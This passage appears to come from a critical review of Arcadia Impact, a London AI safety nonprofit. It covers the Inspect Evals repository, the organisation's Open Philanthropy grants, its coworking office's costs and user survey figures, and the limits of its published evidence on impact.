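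Much of the work on the collection is rebuilding tests from published papers so that anyone can run them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes groups of five to ten volunteer engineers who work for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer plans how to rebuild a test, writes the code and checks a partner's work. The volunteers then run leading AI models on the rebuilt tests to check whether the scores are within 5% of the published ones. Running a whole test is often too expensive, so they may use only 10–20% of the questions or spend no more than $100, which can miss rare problems.

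The collection had more than 70 tests in July 2025 and more than 90 that September. *Inspect Evals* (2025), Arcadia Impact's appeal for funding, includes statements from grateful users, among them five researchers and engineers at the AI Security Institute, one of whom called the collection core to his work. Arcadia had asked for these statements, so they were likely to be favourable. But it also reported complaints from users in the British and American governments. Some tests crashed, others went wrong without anyone noticing, and users repeated checks themselves because they didn't trust the code. Arcadia blamed much of this on the poor quality of the original research code, and wanted the money partly to fix it.

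ASET also aims to move engineers into full-time safety careers, but the evidence that it does is again limited to individual cases. Matt Fisher, an engineer with 20 years of experience, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became ASET's main paid engineer in January 2025. Arcadia doesn't appear to have published how many people volunteered or how many of them changed careers.

It is unclear how much of this work ASET still does. Jay mentioned a restructure, and Generality Labs, another London non-profit, now names itself as the collection's maintainer in *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Whether it is connected to ASET is also unclear. Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Other engineers can still list tests they host themselves, but they can no longer get their first experience of safety work by submitting code unannounced.

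## Who paid for the work, and what did the organisers learn about funding?

Most of Arcadia's known funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which made five grants totalling about $3.3 million to Arcadia or its programmes between 2022 and 2025.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $445,000 | EA groups at four London universities, and a coworking space for people with EA-related projects |
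| November 2023 | $405,254 | EA and AI safety groups at the same four universities, and a coworking space |
| April 2024 | $288,732 | LASR Labs' fellowship |
| October 2024 | $1,635,580 | The LEAH office, EA groups in London, and AI safety projects including LASR Labs and SAIL |
| June 2025 | $540,344 | An AI governance fellowship |

In 2022 Open Philanthropy was paying for student groups and desks. A year later it gave slightly less and added AI safety groups to the grant's description. In October 2024 it gave four times as much and mentioned SAIL by name for the first time. By Hardie's account, Arcadia was doing less with SAIL and its courses from about then on.

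The LASR and governance grants were entirely for AI safety and total about $829,000, nearly as much as the first two grants combined. The governance grant was presumably for the AI Governance Taskforce, which Arcadia Impact advertises as a research fellowship. No later grant from Coefficient Giving to Arcadia seems to be public.

The funder was changing too. Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, lists the 2022 grant under "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's page on the same grant refers to the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks. Presumably Open Philanthropy renamed the programme and only one page was updated. Hardie attributed Arcadia's own shift to the interest in AI that followed ChatGPT, and that may fully explain it. But Arcadia had one large funder, which gave it a good reason to move in the same direction, and Hardie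 told Gaspar that Open Philanthropy was usually less keen on some parts of Arcadia's work than others.

### Why there is no cost per SAIL participant

BlueDot calculated that its 2022 course cost £440 per student, based on what it spent on the course and how many people it accepted. Neither of those numbers is public for SAIL.

Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia typically raises money for all its projects together. The October 2024 grant therefore covers an office, several student groups, a research programme and SAIL, with no public breakdown. The two earlier grants to Arcadia, which paid for the period when the reading groups were more active, don't mention SAIL. Hardie and Robertson also divided their time between managing the office, the student groups, SAIL and LASR Labs.

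Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space*, a 2024 appeal for help with office rent, gives the closest available figure for the number of SAIL courses. Arcadia had hosted around 11 reading-group cohorts at the office, apparently over the previous year. Some were introductory EA courses and others were in-person AI Safety Fundamentals groups, but Arcadia didn't say how many there were of each or how many people joined.

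Published accounts are unlikely to settle it. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history ARCADIA IMPACT*, a newly registered charity doesn't have to provide information until ten months after its first financial period. In April 2026 the Commission still showed no figures for Arcadia. The charity has existed only since February 2025, so its accounts will cover only the period after SAIL cut back. Some of the earlier money may have gone through a separate company, as the office's application form names Arcadia Impact CIC (a community interest company). That company's accounts would help only if they reported SAIL separately.

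### What the office figures show

Arcadia Impact has published much more about its office than about its courses. In its January 2024 launch post, it reported over 21,000 person-hours in over 2,800 visits by 191 people, including guests, since a move in May 2023. It described this period as about 8.5 months, though it was closer to eight. Visits averaged about seven and a half hours.

Arcadia thought the true totals were higher because people forgot to sign in or out. That is surely right for visits but less certain for hours, since someone who forgets to sign out might add a whole night to the total, depending on how the system works.

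The office then got busier. Arcadia Impact recorded 5,617 visits in the year to June 2024, at a cost of £140,090, or about £25 a visit. Rent made up 76% of the cost, and food made up most of the rest. The total excludes the salaries of the people who ran the office, a job that took them about ten hours a week.

Arcadia also asked users how many extra productive hours a week they gained from working at the office. The average was 6.3 hours in the survey it cited at launch, 6.8 among 57 users in June 2024, and 7.3 among 39 users in 2025. Arcadia valued the June 2024 gain by multiplying 6.8 hours by the roughly 45 people who came in each week, at $50 an hour. This came to about £50,700 a month, more than four times the office's cost. Arcadia called this "a noisy metric", but thought it showed that users were getting a significant benefit.

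Bias is probably a bigger problem than random error, which tends to cancel out across 57 people, and there are signs of bias here. The recorded visits work out at no more than about two and a half a week for each of those 45 people. If each gained 6.8 hours a week, that is nearly three extra productive hours per visit. Some people may well gain that much over working at home, but it seems more likely that the survey respondents were mostly people who came nearly every day, and that Arcadia then applied their average to people who came once or twice, though it left out guests.

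A survey like this can show that people like an office, and why. LEAH's users said they could concentrate better there, work next to their colleagues and use a proper monitor, and that they spent less time buying or making food. It can also record specific events, such as someone getting a part-time job through a person they met at the office. But users can only guess how much they would have done in a library or another shared office, and the survey can't show whether they did anything useful with the extra hours. As with the course surveys, those who left probably didn't reply.

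Charging for desks is a harder test of what the office is worth to people. When Arcadia Impact introduced fees, it expected them to cover about a third of the costs. Its update from around January 2026 said they had covered about 15% over the past year. Arcadia had earlier estimated that the average user was gaining time worth more than £1,000 a month, while a desk in the new office cost about £400, so one might have expected more users to pay. This comparison is a little unfair to Arcadia, because it gave generous discounts, including free places for some students and people at small non-profits, and spending an extra hour on a charity's project doesn't earn the user any money.

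Arcadia moved to a larger office in the same building, and its cost per desk fell from £467 a month to £360. The total bill probably rose slightly, to about £151,000 a year, because the new office had 35 desks instead of 25. Arcadia also got a discount on business rates, the tax on commercial property, by becoming a registered charity. Business rates had made up 12% of the office's costs.

### Depending on one funder

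In the 2025 interview, Hardie put Arcadia's core budget for that year at about $1.6 million, not counting a few other projects. The October 2024 grant was almost exactly the same size, so Open Philanthropy was probably paying for nearly all of Arcadia's core work.

Hardie told Gaspar that Open Philanthropy was a solid grantmaker and that it and Arcadia had built up trust over several years. He recommended its capacity-building team to anyone trying to expand a field-building project. The main drawback he saw was that Arcadia would be in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy changed its priorities or pulled out. Arcadia wanted other funders but was struggling to find them. Gaspar said that most organisations in the field were in the same position, and expected this to continue until another major philanthropist came along.

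The office appeal shows how hard fundraising can be. Arcadia Impact used Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to ask for help with six months' rent, and the donations covered about a week and a half. Robertson was one of the donors and said so in the comments, explaining that no other EA community space had given her so much. Another commenter, Sasha Cooper, objected that the fundraising round was meant to reveal which projects people valued, and that it couldn't do so if organisers gave to their own.

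Arcadia had more success with the British government. By March 2026 it had won a grant for its new alignment team from the Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the AI Security Institute, the fund gives grants of up to £1 million and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Arcadia doesn't seem to have published the size of its grant.

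UK AISI received more than 800 applications to the fund in the first round, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and had expert reviewers assess them. The institute already knew Arcadia from their work on Inspect Evals, which may have helped. But the grant is for a single year-long research project, so it would do little to protect Arcadia's training programmes if Coefficient Giving stopped funding them.

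### Writing reports for a funder

Hardie's practical advice to Gaspar was mostly about keeping reports to funders short. He recommended concentrating on the achievements an organisation is proudest of, because grantmakers have little time. He acknowledged the temptation to explain everything after a busy year, especially when you want to account for all the money. Arcadia usually submitted a main report with links to a longer one on each project, so that funders could choose where to read more.

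Arcadia's funding applications began with a summary and some news about the team. They then briefly set out what Arcadia wanted to do in each programme, followed by the argument for why the work would matter. Hardie also stressed openness and had found Open Philanthropy's guidance on transparent reasoning useful, especially for applications.

This is sensible advice for anyone writing to a busy funder, who can follow the links or ask questions. But the public mostly sees the highlights, and readers can't tell from a list of successes how many things an organisation tried.

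Arcadia Impact's summary of 2025, included in a job notice, gives plenty of numbers but little information about what participants did afterwards. The Orion governance programme supported 57 participants and "placed 2 people into AI policy roles" at think tanks and similar organisations. These may well be the two interns from Orion's pilot, in which case the roles were internships that Orion had arranged itself. Arcadia didn't say what the other 55 went on to do. The AI Governance Taskforce supported 16 professionals, who wrote four papers, but Arcadia didn't say whether any of them moved into AI governance.

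The figures for LASR Labs are hard to reconcile with what LASR has published elsewhere. In the summary, Arcadia counted eight papers from the summer 2024 and spring 2025 rounds, seven of them accepted at NeurIPS workshops. All five summer papers were accepted, which leaves two out of three for the spring, but LASR had reported that half of the spring papers were accepted. A late acceptance or a different way of counting may explain the difference. A reader would need a list of the papers to know which version is right.

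Open Philanthropy presumably saw the longer reports, and it kept giving Arcadia money. This is some evidence that the work was good, since the funder knew more than any outsider. But it publicly explained each grant in only a sentence or two about what the money was for, without saying how well the previous grant had gone.

Hardie said that Open Philanthropy had never rejected an Arcadia proposal outright, but had given some projects less than Arcadia asked for. He thought this could happen when the funder was unsure of a project's value or of how it fitted the funder's priorities. He didn't say which projects had received less. If SAIL was one of them, that would help explain why its courses faded, but neither Arcadia nor Open Philanthropy appears to have said so.
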